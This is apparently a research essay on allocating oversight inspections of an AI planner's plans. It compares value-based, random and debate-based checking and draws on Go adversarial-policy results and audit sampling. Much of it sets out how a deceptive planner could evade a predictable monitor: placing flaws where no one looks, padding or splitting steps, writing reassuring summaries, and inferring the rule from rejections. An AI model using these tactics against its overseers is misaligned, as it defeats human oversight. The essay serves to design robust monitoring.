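Tuisov's proof that some deterministic rule is optimal relies on a fixed probability distribution over the possible situations. Let $c(\mu,\theta)$ be the probability that rule $\mu$ finds a flaw at location $\theta$, and let $c(\mu,p)$ be its average when $\theta$ follows the distribution $p$. If the overseer uses rule $\mu_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and rule $\mu_2$ otherwise, the detection probability is

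$$\lambda\, c(\mu_1,p) + (1-\lambda)\, c(\mu_2,p).$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the better of the two.

An informed planner chooses $\theta$ after learning the rule, which makes $p$ depend on the rule. The overseer now gets the minimum over locations, and mixing can raise it:

$$\min_\theta\big[\lambda\, c(\mu_1,\theta) + (1-\lambda)\, c(\mu_2,\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \lambda \min_\theta c(\mu_1,\theta) + (1-\lambda)\min_\theta c(\mu_2,\theta).$$

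A planner that can predict the overseer's rule can pick a separate location for each rule. If the overseer draws its rule at random, the planner has to pick one location without knowing which rule will be drawn. Suppose a plan has two steps and the overseer can inspect one. Always inspecting the same step, whether the first or the second, gives a worst-case detection probability of 0. Choosing the step by a fair coin flip raises this to 1/2.

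The theorem is still true, but its assumptions no longer describe the overseer's situation. Tuisov's framework excludes procedures whose internal operations change the outside world, and a predictable inspection rule changes it because the planner writes a different plan in response.

### Where the flaw goes

The value-based rule depends on a forecast of where the flaw is, but the planner chooses where to put it. A rule the planner couldn't exploit would have to depend on something it can neither set nor foresee, such as a random draw that gives every harmful step some chance of inspection. The overseer could still favor steps where a flaw would do more damage, provided the planner can't change how much damage is possible there. A low rate of honest mistakes at a step in the past can't justify never checking it.

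### Who writes the evidence

The overseer's estimate of 3.5% for each step in A depends on the planner's description of the step as one that converts records. If a deceptive planner writes exactly what an honest one would have written, the overseer can't tell from the description whether the step is flawed.

The planner also decides how finely to divide the work. Suppose it splits the record conversion into 40 small steps instead of 4, while the branch's total risk stays at 14%. Each step in A then has a 0.35% chance of containing the flaw, less than the 0.5% for a step elsewhere. The value-based overseer therefore spends all four inspections in the other branches and finds only 10% of honest flaws, even though the split didn't move any flaws.

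Choosing steps at random doesn't solve this problem. Four random inspections have a 25% chance of finding a given flaw among the original 16 steps, but a 7.7% chance among 52. To be immune to this, a rule would have to depend on evidence and units that the planner didn't choose. The overseer could estimate risk from the data a step can reach and the operations it would perform, and could treat record conversion as one unit of risk however many steps the planner splits it into. Gathering that evidence takes effort, and checking a whole unit takes longer than checking one small step.

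### What lies below the cut

The planner can also hide a flaw just below the depth where the overseer stops reading. Chess programs address a similar problem by searching further until the position settles. That remedy is unreliable here because the planner writes the summary that determines whether a node looks settled, and a reassuring summary discourages the overseer from reading further.

To be immune, a rule would have to set the depth of inspection by something other than the summary. The overseer could open nodes at random, giving those at every depth some chance of inspection. It could also judge an unopened node by the worst outcome its permissions allow, or approve only the actions it has seen and require the agent to ask again before taking any others. This last option postpones some of the checking until the plan is carried out, and that checking still takes the overseer's time.

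### Shallow traps in chess

Game-playing programs also concentrate their search on the moves they estimate to be best, and researchers have studied how this fails. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) compares UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, with minimax search, which examines every line to a set depth and assumes that both sides play their best moves. The paper defines a trap as a position where a player has just made a move that gives the opponent a forced win, and the trap's level as the depth of that win.

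Shallow traps were common in chess. In 200 grandmaster games, roughly 12% of the positions reached after 47 half-moves (single moves by one side) contained a way into one. Ramanujan and colleagues then gave UCT as much search effort as minimax needed to identify a trap. On UCT's scale, −1 is a certain loss and +1 a certain win, so a move into a trap should score close to −1. On a board with a level-5 trap, UCT scored the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056.

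UCT's estimates for traps deeper than level 3 mostly stayed wrong, above −0.15, even when the search started inside the trap and used ten times the effort of minimax. UCT did recognise the level-3 trap, and some runs found the level-7 trap. In the level-7 case, the winning line was within reach, but UCT spent nearly 95% of its time examining positions deeper than level 7, along lines that seemed more promising.

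Truncation did not cause this failure. An overseer who follows the most suspicious branch to the bottom could similarly miss a flaw near the top of another branch. Checking everything in the top levels would find it, but the work grows exponentially with depth. The chess traps also arose from the rules of the game and were not placed to defeat UCT, whereas a planner can choose where to put a flaw.

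The estimates that guide search have improved greatly since 2010. AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network trained on games against itself, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi. But *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that standard AlphaZero does not routinely find exact play even in Connect Four and Chomp, where its moves could be compared with an exact solution. Errors in the network's estimates affect the search, which produces the targets for the next round of training. A variant with auxiliary supervision came closer to exact play, especially in Chomp.

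### Training an opponent against a Go program

Ramanujan and colleagues considered shallow traps highly unlikely in Go, where the player who controls more of the whole board wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) nevertheless trained an opponent that beats KataGo, which is built much like AlphaZero and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

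The opponent, called an adversary, played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights. When it searched ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved. This procedure approximates a best response, and any success the adversary has gives a lower bound on how exploitable KataGo is.

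The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different strategy, the cyclic attack, in which the adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

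The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one pass through the search tree. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings of stones. In the games KataGo loses, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. By that estimate, further search around the ring has almost no value.

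### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. After further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later networks from the same repair effort and tried two other defenses. The first was nine rounds of alternating training, each of which trained a defender to beat the latest adversary and then a new adversary to beat that defender. The second replaced the convolutional network, which evaluates a position by combining information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer. They trained adversaries against each finished defense.

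| Defense | Adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
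| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same as above | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table almost stopped winning once the defender searched more, although a better attack might still succeed. Each defender in the nine rounds quickly learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program. But the last round's adversary still needed only 26% of the computation that went into its defender, and the separately trained one needed less than 5%.

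In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about these experiments, KataGo's developer explains why the repairs generalise poorly. Cyclic positions vary in an enormous number of ways, such as the size of the ring and the state of the stones inside it, and they are rare in the program's games against itself. An adversary needs to find only one variation that the program handles badly.

The developer gives a different explanation for the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The network's predictions don't change when the repetition rule does, probably because the rule rarely matters in ordinary games. This blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily.

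The published attacks cover networks up to May 2024. KataGo's project page lists stronger networks since then, including a large model from April 2026, and *Transformers Are Here*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, announces a new transformer-based design. Greater strength in ordinary play doesn't show whether these networks can resist a newly trained adversary, and the earlier vision transformer couldn't. Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

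### How far the analogy holds

The Go experiments resemble the oversight problem because an adversary trained against one fixed procedure and found a weakness that years of ordinary play had not exposed. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, which suggests that a planner could also defeat an overseer who is more capable overall.

The games don't isolate the effect of how effort is allocated, though. KataGo may search in the wrong place, but its network also misjudges cyclic positions that it does examine. In the running example, opening the right step always reveals the flaw, so the fall from 70% to 0 comes entirely from where the overseer looks. The Go win rates combine both kinds of error, so they don't estimate how often an informed planner would succeed.

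KataGo also has to finish every game, while an overseer can reject a plan that it doesn't understand. The adversaries could lose any number of training games, but people may investigate or shut down a planner after a few flawed plans. On the other hand, a Go player can only place a stone or pass. A planner writes free text and decides how the tree branches, which gives it many more ways to mislead.

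### If nobody tells the planner the rule

Keeping the rule secret offers an overseer some protection. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An attack on an early version of KataGo also failed against later versions. But a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the strategy from game records alone and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run.

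A deterministic rule is easy to infer if the planner can see the verdicts. Suppose the overseer opens the same four steps in every migration plan, and the planner doesn't know which four. A flaw in a randomly chosen step gets through 75% of the time. If the planner tries a different step after each rejection, it needs about 1.3 flawed plans on average, and at most five, to find a step the overseer never opens. A planner that supplies a node's children on request can learn even faster, because each request shows where the overseer is looking.

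Training can have the same effect on a planner that doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer trains a new planner to imitate the plans that the overseer approved. With a loss of 3, the overseer in the example rejects the 14% of plans with a flaw in A and approves the other 86%, including the 6% with a flaw elsewhere. If the new planner reproduces the approved plans in the same proportions, the share of flawed plans falls from 20% to 7.0%. But every remaining flaw is outside A, so an overseer who keeps inspecting A finds none of them. If those flaws raise the planner's reward, perhaps because skipping a check finishes the job sooner, reinforcement learning can make them more common.

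The developer could change the rule after training, but the planner may adapt again if it learns from verdicts during deployment. The overseer has to keep a deterministic rule secret for as long as the rule is in use, but needs to hide a random draw only until the planner commits to a plan.

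## Inspecting branches at random

If an overseer chooses steps to inspect at random, with the same chance for every step, the planner can't predict which ones the overseer will open. In the running example, four random inspections find a single flaw 25% of the time, wherever the planner puts it. The value-based rule finds an honest flaw 70% of the time and a flaw placed by an informed planner 0% of the time.

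### Counting the samples that miss

Suppose a plan has $N$ steps, $f$ of them flawed, and the overseer inspects $k$ different steps. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ equally likely sets of $k$ steps, and $\binom{N-f}{k}$ of them contain only sound steps. The chance of catching at least one flaw is therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-f}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

An overseer who inspects four of 16 steps at random can draw 1,820 different samples. If one step is flawed, 1,365 of those samples miss it, so the overseer catches it 25% of the time. With two flaws, 1,001 samples miss both, and the overseer catches at least one 45% of the time. With four flaws, the overseer catches at least one 73% of the time. The chance of catching a flaw depends on how many there are but not on where they are, so the planner gains nothing by moving them.

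*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies the same formula to a data holder who may have falsified part of a private dataset and has to reveal a random sample. If one of 1,000 items is bad, a sample of 100 includes it 10% of the time. If ten are bad, the sample includes at least one of them 65% of the time, and if fifty are bad, 99.5% of the time. The formula holds only if the data holder, or the planner in the case of an AI plan, can't change anything after the draw.

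The sample should also have a fixed size. Karamuk and colleagues compare drawing a fixed number of items with deciding at random, separately for each item, whether to include it. If half of 100 items are bad and the sampling rate is 1%, drawing exactly one item finds a bad one 50% of the time. Deciding separately for each item finds at least one bad item only 39.5% of the time, because 37% of the time no items are selected.

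If approving a flawed plan carries a loss of 3, random inspection gives the overseer an expected value of 0.35 against both honest and informed planners, compared with 0.2 for not inspecting. If the loss is 5, approval is worthwhile only when the chance of a flaw is below 16.7%, and four clean results lower that chance from 20% to 15.8%. Random inspection then has an expected value of only 0.05, compared with −0.2 for the predictable rule against an informed planner.

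### One flaw or a flaw rate

For a single flaw, the formula reduces to $k/N$. An overseer who wants a 95% chance of finding it has to inspect 95% of the plan. In the tree with 10,000 leaves, that means 9,500 inspections, or about 790 hours at five minutes each.

Detecting a flaw rate takes much less work. If 1% of the steps in a very large plan are flawed, each random inspection misses with probability 0.99, and $k$ inspections all miss with probability $0.99^k$. This falls below 5% at $k = 299$, which is about 25 hours of work. The plan's length hardly matters. If 100 of 10,000 steps are flawed, 294 inspections are enough.

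But 299 clean inspections only support the claim that fewer than 1% of the steps are flawed. A plan with 10,000 steps could contain 99 flaws, and one flaw is enough to ruin it under AND. The method suits conclusions that hold despite some errors. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) uses the formula to check whether a sample of recounts is large enough, with $f$ set to the smallest number of corrupt vote counts that could have changed the winner. If that number is 50 out of 1,000, 57 random recounts give 95% confidence of finding at least one corrupt count. When a tree has both tolerant and strict nodes, sampling should be weighted by each node's aggregator.

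The chance of finding a flaw also grows as the overseer inspects more plans. A fifth of the plans in the running example are flawed, and four random inspections per plan expose a flaw in 5% of all plans. After 59 plans, the overseer has a 95% chance of having found at least one flaw. By then it will have approved about nine flawed plans, but it will probably know that the planner produces them.

### Flaws that the inspector fails to recognise

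Random inspection prevents the planner from placing a flaw where it knows no one will look, but the planner can still disguise the flaw. If an inspector who examines the flawed branch recognises the flaw with probability $d$, the chance of catching a single flaw is $dk/N$. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, the 25% chance of catching the flaw in the running example falls to 3.4%.

*PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for evaluating data on blockchain marketplaces, accounts for a cheat's choice of where to tamper. An auditor draws data points at random and checks $s$ of the $L$ layers of a neural network's computation on each. If a cheat alters a value passed between two layers, a check of either layer can expose it. Altering a weight inside one layer is safer for the cheat, because only a check of that layer can expose it. The security proof therefore assumes that the cheat alters a weight,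 which gives the auditor an $s/L$ chance of detection for each corrupted point it draws.

A planner would likewise choose the harmful step that is hardest to recognise. Skimming twice as many steps in the same time helps only if a skim catches more than half the flaws that a full reading would, which is unlikely when the flaws are subtle.

### Random descent from the root

The overseer needs a list of every leaf to draw steps with equal probability. If the planner writes out nodes only on request, walking down the tree may be easier. The overseer starts at the root, picks one of its children at random, expands it, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf.

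The chance of reaching a given leaf is the product of $1/(\text{number of children})$ over the nodes above it. In the running example, every step has a chance of $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$, as in uniform sampling. If the planner instead puts one step in one branch and the other fifteen in a second, a descent reaches the lone step with probability $1/2$ and each of the others with probability $1/30$.

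An informed planner hides its flaw among the fifteen steps. Four independent descents find it 12.7% of the time, about half the rate for uniform sampling, because on average half of the descents end at the lone step. If the overseer removes each inspected step from the tree before the next descent, the figure rises to 20.4%.

The planner can exploit descent much further, without adding any steps, by arranging the existing ones in a chain, where each node has one leaf and one child that continues the chain. With sixteen steps, a descent reaches each of the two deepest leaves with probability 1/32,768.

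A random descent is equally likely to reach every leaf if the overseer picks each branch with probability proportional to the number of leaves below it. The overseer may have to rely on the planner for those counts, but it can check them as it descends. The planner must report at least one leaf for every branch, count each leaf as one, and give each node a count equal to the sum of its children's counts.

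If the planner understates the plan's total number of steps, each claimed leaf gets a larger share of the descents. If it overstates the total, the extra descents lead to a node where the numbers don't add up. Each descent therefore finds either the flaw or a false count with probability at least $1/N$, where $N$ is the true total.

### Padding the plan

A planner can dilute a fixed number of inspections by adding harmless steps, as with the 40-way split of record conversion. If it pads the plan to 400 steps, four random inspections have a 1% chance of finding the plan's only flaw, and further padding can push that chance arbitrarily close to zero. The test for a flaw rate has the same weakness. If a plan has 100 flaws among 10,000 steps, 299 random inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Adding 90,000 harmless steps lowers that chance to 26%.

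Inspecting a fixed share of the steps prevents this. According to *vVote* (2014), which describes a verifiable voting system, a sample that covers a share $r$ of the ballots misses all $f$ fraudulent ones with probability of about $(1-r)^f$, provided that $f$ is small relative to the total. Under that condition, the probability barely depends on the total. However, inspecting a quarter of a 400-step plan takes 100 inspections, so the planner can use up the overseer's time by adding steps. An overseer with a fixed budget therefore also has to limit the length of plans, which inconveniences honest planners with long jobs.

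Another defence is to sample units whose number the planner doesn't control. In the database migration, the overseer could draw a few customers at random and follow their records through every step that touches them. If a step drops every customer's consent settings, the overseer would see it in the first record, no matter how many steps the planner wrote. Tracing a record takes longer than inspecting one step, though, and would not reveal a step that deletes the only backup, so the overseer would have to look for steps like that separately.

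### A random floor under targeted inspection

The overseer can also combine random and value-based inspection. Let $b$ be the chance of inspecting any given step outside branch A. The twelve steps there use $12b$ inspections on average, which leaves $4 - 12b$ for the four steps in A, or a chance of $1 - 3b$ each. Since 70% of honest flaws are in A, the overseer catches an honest flaw with probability

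$$0.7(1 - 3b) + 0.3b = 0.7 - 1.8b.$$

An informed planner puts its flaw outside A, where the overseer catches it with probability $b$. Raising $b$ above 0.25 would not help, because the planner would then move the flaw into A. With a loss of 3, the results are:

| $b$ | Chance of catching an honest flaw | Chance of catching an informed planner's flaw | Expected value, honest | Expected value, informed |
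|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 0.125 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 0.485 | 0.275 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

One way to get $b = 0.125$ is to flip a coin for each plan, inspecting all of A on heads and four random steps from the whole plan on tails. Another is to make one or two inspections outside A in every plan, with equal probability, and the rest in A. Both work equally well against a single flaw. If the planner hides two flaws outside A, the second method catches at least one of them 24% of the time, and the coin flip does so 22.5% of the time.

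Each percentage point of protection against the informed planner reduces protection against the honest one by 1.8 points. Suppose the overseer thinks the planner is informed with probability $w$. The overall chance of detection is then $wb + (1-w)(0.7 - 1.8b)$, which is a straight line in $b$, so the best value of $b$ is 0 when $w$ is below about 64% and 0.25 when it is above. An intermediate floor makes sense for an overseer who has no reliable figure for $w$ and wants some protection in either case. If a flaw would do more damage in some branches than in others, a single floor for all of them is no longer best.

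The floor also lets the overseer find out whether its forecast is wrong, which it could never do by inspecting only A. With $b = 0.125$, the overseer makes about 300 inspections outside A over 200 plans. If the forecast is right, those inspections should find 1.5 flaws on average. In the earlier case, where the planner had become good at converting records and 90% of its flaws fell outside A, they would find 4.5 on average.

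*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) uses random checks in this way for power grids. A risk score determines which possible equipment failures to skip, and a uniform random audit of the skipped cases tests how many involve a violation. The proof treats the scores and violations as arbitrary fixed values and requires only that the audit draw be independent of them. The test therefore remains valid even if the score is useless or someone arranged the cases before the draw to undermine the test.

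Checking everywhere can be justified even without an opponent. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) considers an inspector looking for one rare item who knows each candidate's probability of being that item. It argues that no procedure should exclude a candidate whose probability is above zero, since that candidate could be the item.

### Experiments on targeted and uniform checking

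Several groups have measured how much targeted checking improves on uniform checking. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a firm that wants to estimate the average human answer to each of many survey questions, using cheap AI predictions and a limited budget for human answers. With $n_q$ human answers to question $q$, the variance of the estimate is $A_q/n_q$, where $A_q$ is the variation in human answers that the AI predictions leave unexplained. If all questions matter equally and all answers cost the same, the best number of human answers for each question is proportional to $\sqrt{A_q}$, so a question with four times the unexplained variation gets twice as many answers.

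This rule gives every question a share of the inspections, while the value-based rule puts all four in A. Each additional answer to the same question improves an estimated average less than the one before, but each step the overseer opens in A is about as likely as the last to expose the flaw. An overseer measuring flaw rates therefore has more reason to spread its inspections than one trying to catch a single flaw.

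Nobody knows $A_q$ in advance, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from the answers so far and add an allowance for uncertainty. They collect the next human answer on the question where it should reduce the error most for its cost. In simulations with 100 questions, this method matched the accuracy of uniform allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%.

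Uniform allocation was more accurate on the real survey when the budget was below about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, mainly because some questions had only two possible answers. If the first few people happened to agree on one of these questions, the estimated variation fell, and the policy collected few more answers while its average was still wrong. Uniform allocation also did better when Ye and colleagues rescaled the data to make the questions similarly difficult. The human answers came from a fixed pool collected earlier, so the respondents could not react to the policy.

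### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it separately audits returns that look likely to be wrong. The random audits also provide training data for the model that helps select returns for the targeted audits.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues tested whether one procedure could both find unpaid tax and estimate the total. They took the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the population and used each rule to select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Every rule began with two years of random selection, because audit results arrive with a delay.

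| Rule | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimated average | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6M | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted, with some random picks | $41.3M | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 37.6% |

The three targeted rules found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the confidence intervals for the three rules overlapped. Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions gave a badly biased estimate of the average underpayment. Auditing some randomly chosen returns as well cut that bias by more than half and cost little revenue, if any.

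Henderson and colleagues introduced Adaptive Bin Sampling, which sorts the returns into groups by predicted underpayment. It draws a group, with better odds for riskier groups, and then draws a return at random from that group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the IRS can divide each result by that chance to get an estimate that is right on average.

An overseer could do the same with plans. With $b = 0.125$, it would count each flaw found outside A as 8 flaws and each flaw found in A as 1.6. The estimated flaw rate would then be right on average wherever the planner puts the flaws, which is impossible with $b = 0$.

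The estimate is noisy, though. Its standard deviation in the tax data was 31% of the true average, compared with 14.7% for random selection. Another setting reduced the 31% to 24.5% but found $1 million less unpaid tax.

The taxpayers could not respond to any of these rules because they had filed their returns years earlier. If the IRS adopted one of the rules, people could learn what makes a return look risky and change what they report. Henderson and colleagues mention the effect of audit policies on tax evasion as something still to consider.

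### Choosing which solutions to label

AI developers face a similar choice when they pay people to label the steps of mathematical solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used such labels to train a reward model that judges whether each step is correct. The researchers showed labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

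Human labels were too expensive for a controlled comparison, so Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model to label solutions for training smaller ones. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. For 80% of the solutions to be labelled, they chose the wrong-answer solutions that the selector found most convincing, and for the rest they chose the most convincing remaining solutions. They estimate that this made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform selection. The gain seemed to shrink when they selected 200 of the 1,000 solutions, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. Retraining the selector along the way made the process unstable, and they could not work out why.

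One fixed model wrote all the solutions and did not learn from the verdicts, so it could not respond to the targeting. The targeting also relied on an answer key that the model could not change. An overseer who has to approve a migration plan before it runs has no such key.

Later work selects solutions that the judging model is unsure about, which requires no answer key. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with several output heads and requested labels where the heads disagreed or were not confident. With half the labels, this method matched the accuracy of labelling all 100,000 solutions and beat random selection at the same budget by 3.3%. Another AI model supplied the labels. The solutions again came from a fixed pool, so their author could not respond to the selection.

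Selecting by uncertainty misses cases where the judge is confidently wrong, as KataGo was about rings of stones. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) run their verifier several times on each solution and send human experts the solutions on which its verdicts disagree most to label, plus a small share of those on which it is consistent. Like the floor $b$, that small share guards against confident errors. The verifier's score on their benchmark rose from 75.4 after the first stage of training to 83.1 after the last, but the amount of training data also grew, so the rise doesn't measure the benefit of the selection rule. Here too, the solutions were written before the experts saw any of them, so their writers had no chance to adapt.

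*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a setting where the checked model does change in response. In each round of reinforcement learning, the developer obtains correct answers for a selected subset of the prompts, fills in the others by combining the model's own responses, and trains the model on both. The aim is to get the best-performing model from a limited number of labels. The selection rule can affect what the model learns even if the model isn't deceptive. If its responses to an unchecked prompt share an error, the filled-in answer can repeat that error, and training can then reinforce it.

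## Letting an opposing AI choose the branch

Random inspection is no more likely to reach a flawed step than a sound one. A second AI that has read the whole plan might be able to identify a flawed step, which the overseer could then inspect. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a procedure of this kind for questions that people can't judge on their own.

Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a judge then names as winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can say anything that would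 change the judge's mind.

A full comparison of the two places would be a large tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters argue well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as the result of one game between strong Go players is evidence about the opening move. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a hypothesis to test.

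### Debate as an allocation rule

To use debate on a plan, the overseer has the planner submit the complete plan tree, which the planner can't change afterwards. The opponent names the branch it believes contains a flaw, then a node within that branch, and so on down to a single step. The judge inspects that step and approves the plan unless the step is flawed. The planner's reward depends on approval and the opponent's on rejection. At an OR node, the planner says which alternative the agent will use, and the opponent disputes that one.

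In the running example, an opponent that always finds the flaw raises the detection probability $c$ to 1 with a single inspection. The expected value is then 0.8, whether approving a flawed plan loses 3 or 5. Four random inspections give an expected value of 0.35 if the loss is 3 and 0.05 if it is 5.

This rule is deterministic, but it doesn't help the planner even if it knows every detail of the rule, because the opponent chooses after the planner has committed, and its choice depends on where the flaw is. Let $g(\theta)$ be the probability that the opponent finds a flaw at location $\theta$. The planner picks the location where $g$ is smallest, but if $g$ is 1 everywhere, every location is equally bad for it.

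Debate also defeats some of the planner's other tricks. If the planner pads the plan from 16 steps to 400, the overseer still makes only one inspection, because the opponent points to a single step. A reassuring summary doesn't hide the steps beneath it from an opponent that reads them all. In the tree with 10,000 leaves, the opponent picks one of ten children at each of four levels, and the overseer spends five minutes checking one leaf instead of 830 hours checking all of them. The opponent has to read all 10,000 leaves, but that takes computing time rather than the overseer's time.

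An opposing AI also makes it easier to check a majority that a single false report could overturn. If an AI claims that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion, an opponent that has read the papers can point to the misreported one, so the judge inspects one paper instead of 50.

### Cross-examination

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity, a measure of how much the judge has to read. The question is a function $f$ that turns $n$ input bits into a yes or a no. Two debaters who know the input take turns writing messages, one arguing for yes and the other for no. The judge reads individual bits of the input and the messages, and may choose each bit based on the earlier ones. $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$ is the smallest number of bits that lets a judge always reach the right answer, provided that the honest debater plays well, whatever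 the dishonest one does. The messages can be any length, since only the bits that the judge reads count.

The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose that a circuit of AND and OR gates, each with two inputs, computes $f$. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or accepts the computation. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes $\log_2(\text{size})$ bits if the circuit has that many gates, and then three values: the gate's output and its two inputs. This gives

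$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2(\text{size}) + 3.$$

The method works because a false answer must contain a visible error. If Alice's final value is false, the first false value on the way up from the inputs comes out of a gate whose inputs are both right. That value breaks the gate's rule, and Bob can point to it. If Alice computed everything honestly, no such gate exists.

For a plan in which all 16 steps must be sound, the circuit has 15 AND gates. If the gate count is rounded up to 16, the judge reads $4 + 3 = 7$ bits. A second bound in the paper, based on the depth of the circuit, gives 5 bits. The judge uses four of them to follow the opponent's path to one of the 16 steps and one to read the verdict on that step. Any function that depends on all $n$ of its inputs needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 4 here.

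Most of these bits require no judgment. Reading the opponent's path is clerical work, but checking whether "map old fields to new fields" is sound may take an expert an hour. Only the last of the 5 bits requires an inspection. In the 7-bit version, the judge inspects two steps if Bob names a gate at the bottom of the circuit. If he names a higher gate, the judge inspects no steps and only compares three values that Alice wrote. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to the overseer's hours unless the bits that require inspection are counted separately.

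### How far a few queries reach

Irving and colleagues had already shown that debate can settle hard questions. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below $2^{20}$ (about a million), and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, at least one of the counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions along the way and test whether that number is prime.

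In general, if debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this more precise by proving that the functions with a debate query complexity of $O(\log n)$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length help string that depends only on the input's length. To show that $O(\log n)$ queries are enough for every function in PSPACE/poly, they have Alice write out every step of the computation the judge would have performed, and Bob point to one error in it. If the computation takes $n^3$ gates, the judge reads $3\log_2 n + 3$ bits. In the other direction, a judge who reads $a \log_2 n$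 bits can reach at most about $n^a$ places in the record, so the debaters can leave out the rounds the judge never reads, and a polynomial-size table can hold the judge's whole procedure.

The paper gives the example of a million-bit input, which it claims needs about 20 queries regardless of how complex the problem is. That is too optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum for a function that uses all of its inputs, and the upper bound grows with the size of the circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the upper bound is 43 queries, though both numbers are still very small.

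When the overseer inspected alone, all of its protection came from randomness. Randomness adds little here because a capable opponent already directs the judge to the right place. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow the judge to choose queries at random and to be wrong up to a third of the time. Even then, for any function that depends on all $n$ of its inputs, the judge needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$ queries in the worst case. With a million inputs, that is 17 queries instead of 20.

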